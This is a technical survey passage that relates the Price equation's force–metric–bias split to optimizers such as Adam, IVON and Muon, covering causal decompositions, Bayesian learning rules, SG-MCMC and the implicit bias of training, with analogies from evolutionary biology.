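$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and then}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The recipe needs a new metric for each force, whereas the identity matrix and the bias stay the same. Adam's metric is supposed to change, so the equivalent test is whether the *rule* for computing it stays the same, and the rule for $v_t$ does.

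### From a split to a cause

In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, Okasha and Otsuka (2020) ask when the terms of the Price equation measure separate causes. A covariance between fitness and a trait doesn't show that the trait affects fitness, since something else could affect both. Even if the trait does affect fitness, the causal contributions of selection and transmission needn't add up to the total change.

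Their method removes one process and measures how much the result changes. In the first three-variant population, $Mf$ was 0.25, $C\beta$ was −0.025 and $\gamma$ was −0.2, for a total change of 0.025. Removing selection means giving all parents the same fitness, which leaves a change of −0.2, so selection made a difference of +0.225. Removing the 10% shrinkage leaves a change of +0.25, so transmission made a difference of −0.225. The two differences add up to zero, not 0.025, because both include $C\beta$, an interaction term that disappears if we remove either process.

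Another reason to keep momentum out of $C\beta$ is that the carried-over part of the step remains when the current gradient is zero, so it isn't an interaction with the current force.

The split can also depend on a convention about individuals without offspring. In the earliest example, the 10 mm bird left no chicks, so no one can measure how its chicks' beaks would have differed from its own. If they would have been half a millimetre shorter than their parent's, as the other chicks' beaks were, $\gamma$ is −0.5 and $C\beta$ is zero. Price's convention sets the difference to zero for such parents, which makes $\gamma$ −0.33 and $C\beta$ −0.17, with the same sum. For causal questions, Okasha and Otsuka prefer the difference that the chicks would have had, although it is unobservable.

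They conclude that there is "no unique or universally correct causal decomposition" of the Price equation. Removing selection while leaving the rest alone makes sense only if fitness doesn't affect the trait or its transmission. They give the example of a gene that raises fertility but also causes its carriers to move to a place with high radiation. The radiation kills some carriers and causes mutations in the offspring of others, so selection and transmission no longer correspond to separate mechanisms. To know whether this is happening, a biologist needs a causal model, which the equation alone can't supply but data can support or contradict.

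Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that Okasha and Otsuka's account leads to causal structures with hidden common causes, whose effects are impossible to estimate, and then ignores those causes for simplicity. A rich territory, for example, might give a bird both more chicks and larger ones. Okasha and Otsuka include a term for such causes but set it to zero in most of their later analysis. Glymour also finds their counterfactual account poorly justified, and argues that partial derivatives of the equation's right-hand side give a better causal account.

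In the example above, derivatives and removals happen to agree. Let $a$ be the strength of selection and $c$ the strength of the shrinkage, both equal to 1 in the original population. The change in the average is then

$$0.25\,a - 0.025\,ac - 0.2\,c$$

Its derivatives at $a = c = 1$ are 0.225 and −0.225. They equal the differences we got by removing each process because the change is linear in each strength separately. So the choice between the two accounts doesn't matter here, though the hidden causes still would.

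In *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Frank (2026) derives the Price equation from the product rule for finite changes, $\Delta(bx) = b\,\Delta x + x'\,\Delta b$, where the prime marks the new value. He calls the split into two terms purely descriptive. A causal reading requires interpreting the regression coefficients as effects and choosing a what-if comparison, including what to hold fixed. He accepts that this choice usually has a subjective element.

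Frank points out that economists use the same rule to explain wage gaps. Suppose one group of workers has 12 years of schooling and earns 2 dollars an hour per year of schooling, while another has 15 years and earns 3 dollars per year. Their hourly wages are 24 and 45 dollars, a gap of 21. The extra schooling explains 6 dollars of the gap at the first group's rate and 9 at the second group's. The 3-dollar difference is again an interaction, and the choice of reference group determines whether it is assigned to schooling or to the pay rate. Frank notes that economists have studied this choice for decades, and he thinks their lessons apply to any split of this kind.

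### When the update rule is known

Frank distinguishes between describing a change and deducing it. To describe a change, one observes the frequencies before and after it and defines fitness as their ratio. Most learning algorithms deduce the change by starting with a state and a rule and calculating the result. The recipe for a metric without bias is descriptive, since it can't give $M$ until the step is known. An optimizer's code is deductive and includes a line that computes the metric, so we don't need to infer the metric from the steps.

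Okasha and Otsuka need a causal model because nobody can read off how a bird's genes, fitness and offspring affect one another. Much of this difficulty disappears with an optimizer, because a programmer can read off how the mini-batch, the running averages and the parameters produce the next step. There are still common causes, since in Adam the mini-batch affects both the force and the metric, but they needn't be hidden. One can save the complete state of a run, change the gradient by hand and recompute the next step with everything else unchanged.

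We still have to choose what to hold fixed. Suppose Adam has $s = 0.95$ and $v_{t-1} = 1$, and the current gradient rises from 1 to 10. If we hold the metric fixed, the step grows by $9\eta$, which is the gradient's effect through the force alone. If we let the metric respond, as it does in the real optimizer, the step grows by only $3.1\eta$, which is the gradient's full effect. Both are correct, so when we describe "the effect of the force" we have to say whether the metric is held fixed.

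The choice between removing a cause and varying it slightly also matters more here than in the population example. Under the sign rule, raising a gradient from 1 to 1.01 doesn't change the step, so the derivative is zero, but removing the gradient changes the step from $\eta$ to zero. Applying Glymour's proposal directly to this rule would therefore give the gradient no causal effect almost everywhere, even though it determines the direction of every step.

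The same freedom affects comparisons over time. In an earlier example, a steady gradient doubled from 1 to 2, and after 700 steps Adam's step was 1.26 times its original length because the metric had fallen to 0.63 of its old value. Frank's product rule permits using the old metric as the reference, in which case the stronger gradient added 1 and the smaller metric took away 0.74. It also permits using the new metric, in which case the gradient added 0.63 and the fall in the metric, now measured at the old gradient, took away 0.37.

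A complete causal account of one step is not enough to determine what a term contributes to the whole run, because changing one step moves the parameters, which changes every later gradient and, under Adam, every later metric.

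## Comparing the decomposition with other general formulas for optimizers

Frank's formula fits every optimizer, so it gives no basis for choosing one over another. A general formula that helps with design has to exclude some optimizers. Three older formulas do so by assuming that training adjusts a probability distribution, that each step should gain as much as possible for its size, or that the parameters should end up as samples from a known distribution.

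### The Bayesian learning rule

Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, replace the single parameter vector with a distribution $q$ over parameter vectors. They look for the $q$ that maximizes expected performance plus entropy, a measure of how spread out $q$ is. Without the entropy, the best $q$ would shrink to a point at the peak. $U$ here covers the whole training set and includes the logarithm of a prior. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the best $q$ of all is then the Bayesian posterior. Khan and Rue restrict $q$ to a family that is easy to calculate with, such as Gaussians, and improve it by natural-gradient steps:

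$$\nu_{t+1} = \nu_t + \eta\,F_q^{-1}\,\nabla_\nu\big(\mathrm{E}_q[U] + \mathrm{Ent}(q)\big)$$

Here $\nu$ is the list of numbers that specifies $q$, and $F_q$ is the Fisher matrix of $q$ itself, not of the network's predictions. For a Gaussian with mean $\bar\theta$ and covariance $V$, the rule becomes

$$V_{t+1}^{-1} = (1-\eta)\,V_t^{-1} + \eta\,\mathrm{E}_q[K], \qquad \Delta\bar\theta = \eta\,V_{t+1}\,\mathrm{E}_q[\nabla U]$$

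where $K$ is the curvature matrix. The second equation is $Mf$ with $M = \eta V_{t+1}$. The first equation supplies the next metric, which Frank's derivation leaves to the designer. In the canyon, with both variances starting at 1 and $\eta = 0.1$, the inverse variance in the steep direction goes from 1 to 10.9 to 19.8 and eventually to 100, while in the shallow direction it stays at 1. After that, each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance in both directions.

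With $\eta = 1$ and no entropy, the first equation reduces to Grimmer's formula for how selection shrinks the variance of a population without mutation. With the entropy included, the contribution of past curvature is multiplied by $1-\eta$ at each step, and the variance settles at a positive value.

Frank derives the same objective from the Price equation in a discussion of variational Bayes, the general method of fitting an approximate posterior. But he writes that any learning method that improves the objective can be used, so he has no counterpart to Khan and Rue's update rule.

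Different families for $q$ lead to different optimizers. A Gaussian with a fixed covariance gives gradient descent, and one with an adjustable covariance gives Newton's method when $\eta = 1$, provided one evaluates the derivatives at the mean of $q$ instead of averaging them over $q$. Some networks have weights that can only be −1 or +1, so the loss has no gradient with respect to them. Khan and Rue describe how Meng and colleagues gave each weight a probability of being +1 and took the gradient with respect to those probabilities, which led to a new optimizer, BayesBiNN.

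### How an Adam-like rule comes out

To get close to Adam, Khan and Rue make the Gaussian's covariance diagonal. Each parameter then has its own scaling, which is a running average of its curvature. Getting from there to RMSProp takes several approximations:

- Evaluate the gradient and the curvature at the mean of $q$.
- Estimate both from a mini-batch.
- Let the scaling change more slowly than the parameters do.
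- Replace the curvature with the squared gradient.
- Divide by the square root of the running average, not by the average itself.

Adam also needs momentum, which Khan and Rue add as a multiple of the previous change in $\nu$. This term does not follow from the Bayesian objective.

With full-data gradients in the canyon, the first three changes leave the scaling at 100 and 1 everywhere. The last two replace it with Adam's scaling, which depends on how far each parameter is from the peak. The square root changes the ratios between parameters, for example from 100:1 to 10:1. Khan and Rue count it among "minor differences" and explain it as a correction for a factor that depends on batch size, but that factor is the same for every parameter, so correcting for it would not change the ratios. The Bayesian rule therefore accounts for Adam's running average and its separate scaling of each parameter,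 but not for the scaling's values.

Khan and Rue's rule can reproduce existing algorithms, but they don't claim that this explains why those algorithms work well. A better test of the rule is the performance of an optimizer built to follow it more closely than Adam does.

### IVON

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, built one by putting back some of what the approximations remove. Their optimizer, IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), keeps a mean $\bar\theta$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each parameter. At every step it draws a parameter vector $\theta$ from $q$, computes the mini-batch gradient of performance there, and estimates each parameter's curvature as

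$$\hat h = -\,g(\theta)\,\frac{\theta - \bar\theta}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose a parameter has a curvature of 100, its mean is one unit from the peak, and $\sigma$ is 0.1. A draw 1.1 units from the peak has a gradient of −110 and gives a curvature estimate of 1,100. A draw 0.9 units from the peak has a gradient of −90 and gives an estimate of −900. The two estimates average to 100, the true curvature.

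Apart from its sign, the average of $\hat h$ is the regression slope of the gradient on the parameter across the draws. Frank's force is also a regression slope, and IVON has an actual population of draws to calculate one from. Single estimates are very noisy, so IVON averages them over a long period. Shen and colleagues recommend a decay rate of around 0.99995, which corresponds to a memory of about 20,000 steps. An extra term keeps the average, $h$, from becoming negative. The step is then

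$$\Delta\bar\theta = \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t - \delta\,\bar\theta}{h + \delta}$$

where $\hat m_t$ is the corrected running average of the gradients and $\delta$ is the weight decay. There is no square root. The decay comes from the prior, so it belongs to the force and, unlike AdamW's, goes through the metric. Here the Bayesian rule makes a choice that the Price equation leaves open, and it is the opposite of Frank's.

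Shen and colleagues compared IVON with AdamW on language models of the GPT-2 design, each trained on 49.2 billion tokens, and with AdamW and SGD on image classifiers. Lower perplexity and higher accuracy are better:

| Model and measure | AdamW | SGD | IVON |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125 million parameters, perplexity | 18.1 | – | 17.9 |
| GPT-2, 355 million parameters, perplexity | 14.5 | – | 14.1 |
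| GPT-2, 773 million parameters, perplexity | 13.0 | – | 12.6 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy | 75.2% | 76.6% | 77.5% |

Shen and colleagues also report that a training run takes nearly the same amount of computation as with AdamW. The gains are real but small, and the comparison isn't quite even. For the language models, they took AdamW's settings from earlier work but chose IVON's by a grid search on a smaller model. The ImageNet score comes from averaging the predictions of 64 networks drawn from $q$, although a single network at the mean of $q$ still reaches 77.3%.

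The fine-tuning results are weaker. On DeBERTaV3, a language model with 440 million parameters, IVON beat Shen and colleagues' own AdamW runs on six of eight tasks. But the AdamW scores published by the model's developers were at least as high as IVON's on all eight. Shen and colleagues say they couldn't reproduce those scores.

More persuasive evidence comes from $\sigma$, because the Bayesian rule gives it a meaning that can turn out to be wrong. It should measure how uncertain each parameter is. Shen and colleagues used it to estimate, during training, how badly the network would do on each training image if it had never seen that image. On ImageNet, the average of these estimates closely followed the loss on unseen test images. The same calculation with AdamW's squared gradients gave values that fell close to zero, more like the training loss. (This is the weakness of squared gradients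 that came up in the dispute over Fisher information.)

The variances are also useful after training. When Shen and colleagues merged five fine-tuned models into one, weighting by IVON's $h$ worked about as well as weighting by a curvature estimate that needs another pass through the data. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses IVON to measure a model's uncertainty by averaging over networks drawn from $q$.

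Averaging over $q$ also favours flat peaks. At a variance of 0.01, a peak with a curvature of 100 loses 0.5 in expected performance, while a peak with a curvature of 1 loses 0.005. Shen and colleagues hypothesize that this explains part of IVON's accuracy. IVON also depends on practical choices that don't follow from the Bayesian rule, such as the starting value of $h$ and a limit on step size in language models. It works poorly with batch normalization, a common component of image classifiers.

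### Steepest descent and Muon

Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, start from the step instead of a distribution. They choose the step that gains the most, to first order, after a penalty on its size:

$$\Delta\theta = \arg\max_d\left(g^\top d - \frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert d\rVert^2\right)$$

The added assumption is the norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert$, which measures the size of a step. Frank also balances gain against a penalty in his argument for inverse curvature, but his penalty always has the quadratic form $d^\top M^{-1}d$, which many norms don't have.

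The difference matters for a layer's weight matrix. Suppose the gradient for a two-by-two weight matrix is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Three norms give three different directions:

| What the norm measures | Direction of the step | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Root of the sum of squared entries | $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ | Gradient descent |
| Largest entry | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | Adam without averaging |
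| Largest factor by which the matrix stretches an input (spectral norm) | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | Muon without momentum |

The step in the second row doubles any input along (1, 1) and turns any input along (1, −1) into zero, so it doesn't change the layer's response to inputs along (1, −1), even though the gradient shows that changing that response would improve performance. The step in the third row changes the response by the same amount in both directions. Limiting the spectral norm makes sense for a layer because it limits how much one step can change the layer's output for an input of a given length.

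For a gradient matrix whose rows are linearly independent, Muon's direction is

$$(GG^\top)^{-1/2}\,G$$

This fits $Mf$, since $(GG^\top)^{-1/2}$ is positive definite. In the example, this matrix is $\tfrac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$. But $M$ then changes with every gradient, while the norm stays the same throughout training. The sign rule's metric, $\eta/|g|$, also changes constantly while its norm stays fixed. By van Veelen's test, which is whether a quantity stays constant as conditions change, the norm is the better description of both rules.

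The norm also leads to a prediction about weight decay. If every Muon step has a spectral norm of $\eta$, then

$$\lVert W_{t+1}\rVert \le (1-\eta\lambda)\,\lVert W_t\rVert + \eta$$

so the weight matrix $W$ can't settle at a spectral norm above $1/\lambda$. This is AdamW's limit on the largest weight, with a different norm. At $\lambda = 0.1$, no layer should end up stretching an input more than tenfold. (Versions of Muon that rescale their steps have a correspondingly different limit.) A step written only as $Mf + b$, with an unrestricted $M$, has no such limit.

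Jordan and colleagues, including Bernstein and Newhouse, introduced Muon later in 2024, in *Muon*. Muon applies the formula to the running average of gradients and approximates the inverse square root with a few rounds of matrix multiplication. They reported a 1.35-fold improvement on the previous speed record for training a small language model to a fixed loss. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot AI added weight decay and adjusted the step for each matrix's shape. They estimated that Muon needed about half of AdamW's computation to reach the same loss.

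Such figures can be inflated when the older optimizer is poorly tuned. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned each optimizer carefully and found smaller gains. The best optimizers that rescale whole matrices, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion.

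The steepest-descent view has a strong practical record through Muon. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in 2025, with a variant of Muon, and DeepSeek used Muon for most of the parameters in its 2026 models. But Bernstein and Newhouse switch off Adam's running averages to make Adam fit the view, and their formula doesn't determine which norm suits which layer.

### Noise that fixes the long-run distribution

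Neither of these formulas restricts mini-batch noise. Ma, Chen and Fox (2015), in *A Complete Recipe for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, start from the requirement that a process should visit each state $z$ in proportion to $e^{U(z)}$. They showed that, under mild conditions, every continuous random process of this kind has the form

$$dz = \big[(D + Q)\,\nabla U + \Gamma\big]\,dt + \sqrt{2D}\;dW$$

Here $dW$ is the increment of a standard Brownian motion, $D$ is symmetric and positive semidefinite, and $Q$ is skew-symmetric ($Q^\top = -Q$). The term $\Gamma$ corrects for how $D$ and $Q$ vary with position.

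$D$ appears in both the climbing term and the noise term, so measuring the noise also determines the dissipative part of the motion. Frank's form does not link the metric to the noise in this way.

The rotational part, $Q\nabla U$, is where momentum goes. Let the state be a position $\theta$ and a velocity $p$, and subtract $\tfrac{1}{2}p^2$ from performance, so that the gradient for the whole state is $(g, -p)$. With

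$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & a \end{pmatrix}$$

the position changes at a rate of $p$, and the velocity at a rate of $g - ap$ plus noise. If $g = 1$ and $p = 2$, the rotational part moves the state along (2, 1), while the gradient is (1, −2). These directions are at right angles, so the rotation neither raises nor lowers the total, just as a frictionless ball exchanges height for speed. The friction $a$ and the noise together produce the long-run distribution.

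Momentum can therefore change how quickly the process explores, but not how often it visits each position in the long run. Frank's bias term doesn't imply this, because it can also include changes that alter the long-run distribution.

The correction $\Gamma$ matters when the noise varies between regions. Suppose performance is the same everywhere, but $D$ is four times as large in one region as in another of the same size. Without the correction, the process spends four times as long in the less noisy region, but with it the process spends equal time in both. Anyone adding noise to an optimizer with an adaptive metric can use this result to see what has to change in the update.

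Ma, Chen and Fox used their formula to build a new sampler, stochastic gradient Riemann Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which combines momentum with a position-dependent metric. They tested it on simulated data and on a stream of Wikipedia articles. Their guarantee doesn't cover most ordinary training, because mini-batch noise rarely has the shape that $D$ requires and practical step sizes are often too large for a continuous-time result to be accurate.

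### What has come from Frank's form

Frank's paper introduces no new optimizer and reports no experiments. It suggests that methods of estimating curvature might inform evolutionary biology, that Kalman filters might inspire refinements to optimizers, and that standard methods might benefit from more levels of learning.

The suggestion about Kalman filters is the easiest to compare with earlier work. A Kalman filter tracks a changing quantity through noisy measurements. Frank writes its update as $Mf$, where $M$ is the covariance of the errors in the current estimate. The filter predicts its next $M$ from an explicit model of how the quantity changes, whereas Adam averages past squared gradients. Researchers had already tried such models in optimizers. Khan and Rue cite Aitchison (2020) for deriving deep-learning optimizers by Bayesian filtering, the general method behind Kalman filters,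 and Ollivier (2018) for linking Kalman filters to the natural gradient.

For learning on several levels, Frank applies the Price equation twice, once to groups and once to the individuals within them:

$$\Delta\bar\theta = M_B f_B + b_B + \mathrm{E}\big(M_g f_g + \tilde b_g\big)$$

The subscript $B$ marks change between groups, and $g$ marks change within one. He compares this with the look-ahead optimizer, which runs an ordinary optimizer for several steps and then moves a stored copy of the parameters part way towards the result. But one training run is one group, so the designer has to supply $M_B$, just as they have to supply the metric for a single network.

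His most specific proposal concerns stochastic weight averaging, which trains a network, then keeps training it and averages the parameters it passes through. He suggests that in difficult cases one could alternate between averaging, testing performance and further training. He doesn't say how often to alternate or how much improvement to expect, so the proposal isn't yet a prediction.

As of October 2026, a first search had found no optimizer, experiment or quantitative prediction derived from the decomposition. An arXiv query for the force-metric-bias law returned only Frank's paper. This is weak evidence of absence, because the search didn't trace citations and could have missed work that uses different terms. The journal version is also less than a year old. Grimmer discusses the decomposition, but he derives his relation between metric and noise from his own population model.

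Other attempts to describe learning in Price's terms don't fill the gap. *Natural selection is empirical risk minimisation* (Stillwell, 2026, a Research Square preprint that has not been peer reviewed) treats negative mean fitness as the loss. Selection is then a gradient step within a fixed class of models, and transmission changes the class itself. Stillwell compares transmission to meta-learning (learning how to learn) and to searching for better network architectures. On this reading, even the half millimetre that every chick's beak lost would count as a change of architecture. For Frank, transmission corresponds instead to momentum and weight decay.

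Unlike Frank, Stillwell tests a quantitative claim. Stillwell calculates a bound of the kind used in learning theory from the effective population size and genetic diversity of nine types of cancer, and reports a correlation of 0.96 between this bound and how fast treatment-resistant tumours progressed. The rounded values in the preprint's table give a correlation of about 0.95 for the bound and 0.94 for genetic diversity alone, so the learning theory adds almost nothing to the older idea that more varied populations adapt faster.

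## Predicting which solution training reaches

Without noise, an optimizer comes to rest where $Mf + b = 0$. If the bias $b$ is zero there and the metric $M$ is positive definite, the force $f$ must also be zero. The metric therefore can't add or remove resting points, but it can influence which one a run reaches when there are several.

### One equation, two unknowns

In the earlier example of solution preference, every point on the line $2x+y=5$ was a perfect solution. Let performance be $U = -\tfrac12(2x+y-5)^2$, which has the same solutions, and let training start at $x = y = 0$. Subtracting $\tfrac12(x-y-1)^2$ from performance adds a second equation, $x-y=1$, and leaves $(2, 1)$ as the only perfect solution.

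| Method | One equation | Two equations |
|---|---|---|
| Small plain gradient steps | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Momentum | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Fixed metric with 1 and 4 on the diagonal | (1.25, 2.5) | (2, 1) |
| Sign steps that shrink over time | (1.67, 1.67) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient steps with an L2 penalty of 0.5 | (1.82, 0.91) | (1.84, 0.86) |

With one equation, the gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), so plain gradient steps follow that direction until they meet the line. Momentum averages past gradients, which all lie along (2, 1), so it may overshoot the line but comes back along the same direction. This assumes the running average starts at zero. With $\eta = 0.1$, $u = 0.9$ and an initial running average of (1, −2), the run also moves sideways and ends at (2.9, −0.8).

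The fixed metric changes the direction (2, 1) to (2, 4), and the sign rule changes it to (1, 1). Each method follows its new direction to the line. Adam without its constant $c$ ends at the same point as the sign rule.

Only the regularization penalty changes the points where training can come to rest. It still pulls the parameters toward zero on the line where the data's gradient vanishes, so training stops short of that line. Calling this pull a force or a bias doesn't change the result.

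With two equations, the metric affects only the path to the solution. Starting from zero, plain gradient descent first moves along (11, 4) and the fixed metric along (11, 16), but both end at (2, 1). Sign steps first raise $x$ and $y$ together to about 1.33, then $y$ returns to 1 while $x$ continues to 2. If the sign steps stay the same size, the parameters keep oscillating around the solution.

The form $Mf$ predicts nothing about the one-equation case until $M$ is specified. For any direction that leads to the line, the construction used earlier to show that the assignment isn't unique gives a positive definite matrix that turns (2, 1) into that direction. A suitable fixed metric can therefore take the run to any point on the line, even (10, −15).

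### Nearest solutions under squared error

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved the general version for linear models. They assume that there are fewer training examples than parameters, that some setting of the parameters fits every example exactly, and that the run reaches zero loss.

Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input, so gradient descent can only add multiples of the inputs to the starting parameters. It can reach exactly one perfect solution, the one nearest the start. For instance, a run that starts at (0, 2.5) ends at (1, 3). Mini-batches don't change this, because their gradients are combinations of the same inputs. Momentum doesn't change it either, if the parameters and velocity both start at zero.

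A fixed metric changes what "nearest" means. The run then minimizes

$$(\theta-\theta_0)^\top M^{-1}(\theta-\theta_0)$$

among the perfect solutions, where $\theta_0$ is the start. In the table, that is $x^2 + y^2/4$, which is 3.125 at (1.25, 2.5) and 4.25 at (2, 1).

The learning rate starts to affect the end point when the metric changes with position. In one of Gunasekar and colleagues' examples, the equation is $x+2y=1$, the loss is $(x+2y-1)^2$, training starts at (1, 1), and the metric has $x$ and $y$ on its diagonal. Very small steps lead to (0.5, 0.25). With $\eta = 0.1$, the first step lands on (0.6, 0.2), which also solves the equation, so the run stops there. Both runs use the same rule for $M$ and the same formula for $f$. Momentum can also change the end point when the metric varies with position.

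Under squared error, Gunasekar and colleagues found no simple rule for predicting the solution when no fixed matrix can express the norm. When they used one such norm on two equations with three unknowns, the end point depended on the learning rate, and even in the limit of tiny steps it wasn't the solution with the smallest norm. The result in the table, where sign steps reach the solution whose largest weight is smallest, therefore doesn't generalize to all such norms.

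### Largest margins in classification

The theorems are stronger for classifiers. Suppose a model with parameters $x$ and $y$ must give a positive score to one training example with input (2, 1). The score is $2x+y$, and the loss is $e^{-(2x+y)}$. No finite parameters bring this loss to zero, so training raises the score forever and the parameters never converge, though their ratio can.

With several examples, the natural measure is the margin, the smallest score in favour of the correct label that any example gets when the parameter vector has size 1. The direction with the largest margin depends on how we measure size. For the single example, it is (2, 1) if size means ordinary length (the $\ell_2$ norm) and (1, 1) if size means the largest absolute weight (the $\ell_\infty$ norm).

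Gunasekar and colleagues proved that steepest descent under any norm approaches the largest margin for that norm. The proof assumes a linear model, separable data (some parameters classify every example correctly), an exponential loss and small enough steps. The starting point doesn't affect the final direction, because the parameters grow until it is negligible by comparison. But they also proved that AdaGrad's accumulated squared gradients stay finite. The early steps therefore permanently affect its metric, and the final direction can depend on the starting point and the learning rate.

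The ratio $x/y$ can take a very long time to approach 2, the limit given by the theorem. When plain gradient descent starts at (0, 2.5) with $\eta = 0.1$ on the single example, the parameters are about (4.2, 4.6) after a million steps and about (9.8, 7.4) after a trillion. The score grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the influence of the starting point fades just as slowly.

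Momentum doesn't change the final direction here either. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Does Momentum Change the Implicit Regularization on Separable Data?*, proved this for linear models on separable data, for full batches and mini-batches, with a constant learning rate below a limit. Any constant momentum factor from zero up to but not including 1 is allowed. The difficulty in the proof is that momentum sometimes raises the loss, so the loss alone can't show that training makes progress. For full batches they instead tracked

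$$\text{loss} + \frac{u}{2(1-u)\eta}\,\lVert\text{last step}\rVert^2$$

which falls at every step, much as friction drains the total energy of a rolling ball. (Their paper prints $u$ and $1-u$ the other way round in this formula.)

Full-batch Adam reaches a different solution depending on whether the constant $c$ in its denominator is zero. When $c$ is positive, the gradients eventually become much smaller than $c$, and Adam turns into Polyak's method, as in the limiting case discussed under momentum. Wang, Meng and colleagues proved that for positive $c$ Adam reaches the largest $\ell_2$ margin, like gradient descent. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, set $c$ to zero, so Adam never turns into Polyak's method. They proved that it then reaches the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin, like sign steps.

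Which theorem is relevant to a real run depends on when it stops. Zhang and colleagues argue that people seldom train until the gradients are as small as $c$, which is usually $10^{-8}$, and their simulations with $c$ included fit the $\ell_\infty$ result. Their proof also requires $u \le s$, a first gradient with no zero entries, and a learning rate that falls to zero but has an infinite sum. If the learning rate falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the gap to the largest margin shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/4}$, which is much faster than gradient descent's logarithmic rate.

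Batching can also change the result. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) gives data sets on which Adam reaches the largest $\ell_2$ margin when it uses one example per step, although full-batch Adam tends to maximize the $\ell_\infty$ margin. This can happen, for example, when every input entry is +1 or −1. A single example's gradient then has the same size in every coordinate, so $v$ is also the same in every coordinate and Adam scales all parameters alike. In a full-batch gradient, the examples' contributions partly cancel, by different amounts in different coordinates, so the gradient's size varies across coordinates. Signum, which steps by the sign of the running average, reaches the largest $\ell_\infty$ margin at any batch size. To predict which solution Adam reaches, we therefore need to know the data and how the optimizer draws its batches, as well as Adam's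 formula for $M$.

### Beyond linear models

Changing how the model uses its parameters can move the end point even if the optimizer stays the same. In the one-equation example, suppose we write $x = p^2$ and $y = q^2$ and run plain gradient descent on $p$ and $q$. By the chain rule, $x$ and $y$ move as if their metric had $4x$ and $4y$ on the diagonal, so the larger of the two moves further for the same gradient and the gap between them grows. From $x = y = 0.0001$, gradient descent with small steps ends near (2.49, 0.02), with almost all the weight on $x$. Plain gradient descent on $x$ and $y$ themselves ends near (2, 1). Both runs have $M = \eta I$ and no bias in the parameters they train.

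Gunasekar and colleagues studied a version in which a matrix $W = UU^\top$ defines a linear classifier and the optimizer trains the factor $U$ (here a matrix, not performance). If the updates and gradients settle into fixed directions, the final direction of $U$ satisfies the first-order conditions for the smallest factor that classifies every example with a margin of at least 1. The smallest such factor gives a $W$ with the smallest sum of singular values, which favours matrices of low rank. Gradient descent on $W$ itself does not favour low rank in this way.

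For deep networks, the clearest results are about homogeneous ones, in which doubling every parameter multiplies the output by a fixed power of 2. Wang, Meng and colleagues cite a proof that once gradient descent has classified all the training data correctly, the direction of the network's parameters approaches one that meets the first-order conditions for maximizing the $\ell_2$ margin. Such a direction needn't have the largest margin, or even a large one. The paper also cites an extension of this result to RMSProp and to Adam without momentum.

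More recent work covers some non-homogeneous networks and the effects of noise. *Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning* (2026) cites results in which random label errors favour flatter solutions, and others in which mini-batch noise favours sparse solutions in models like the $p^2$, $q^2$ example. These results depend on the covariance of the noise, which Frank's $\xi$ does not specify.

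A language model trained for one pass over its data is further from meeting the assumptions of these theorems. The same words can continue in different ways, so no parameters predict every token with certainty, and training stops long before any limiting direction could appear. In such models, claims about a single step are easier to check than claims about the final solution. *Control Allocation in Neural Network Optimization* (2026) tests how an optimizer's inputs change the next update by replaying that update from the same saved state, and acknowledges that the result doesn't determine where the run ends.

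### Populations on peaks and ridges

A population below a single fitness peak resembles the two-equation case. In Lande's equation, the response to selection is zero only where the slope of fitness is zero. The genetic covariance matrix affects the population's path and speed, but the population still ends at the peak.

When many states are equally fit, the matrix can influence which one a population reaches. Suppose fitness depends only on twice a bird's extra beak length plus its extra beak depth, measured from today's averages, and is highest wherever that total is 5. The population from earlier, with variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1, evolves in the direction (5, 3) and stops at (1.92, 1.15). A population with equal variances and no covariance stops at (2, 1). This assumes that the matrix keeps its proportions, though selection may change them. Genetic drift then moves both populations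 along the ridge of equally fit beaks.

In 1996 Dolph Schluter proposed that species tend to diverge in the directions in which they have the most genetic variation, which he called genetic lines of least resistance. But this tendency may not last. Biologists measure a trait's evolvability as its genetic variance divided by the square of its mean. *Genetic constraints predict evolutionary divergence in Dalechampia blossoms* combines typical estimates of evolvability (0.1%) and selection strength (0.9) and finds that a trait would double in 770 generations. At that speed, populations should reach their fitness peaks long before they become separate species, so differences in evolvability should not affect how the species end up differing.

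Holstad, Voje and colleagues (2024), in *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, found that they do leave one:

| What they compared | Data | Extra divergence when evolvability is 1% higher | Share of differences in divergence explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Populations | 2,011 population averages for 280 traits in 33 species | 0.46% (± 0.05) | 30% |
| Species | 676 species averages for 130 traits in 96 species | 0.36% (± 0.08) | 12% |
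| Samples within a fossil series | 10,594 samples in 589 series from 150 lineages | 0.42% (± 0.04) | 37% |

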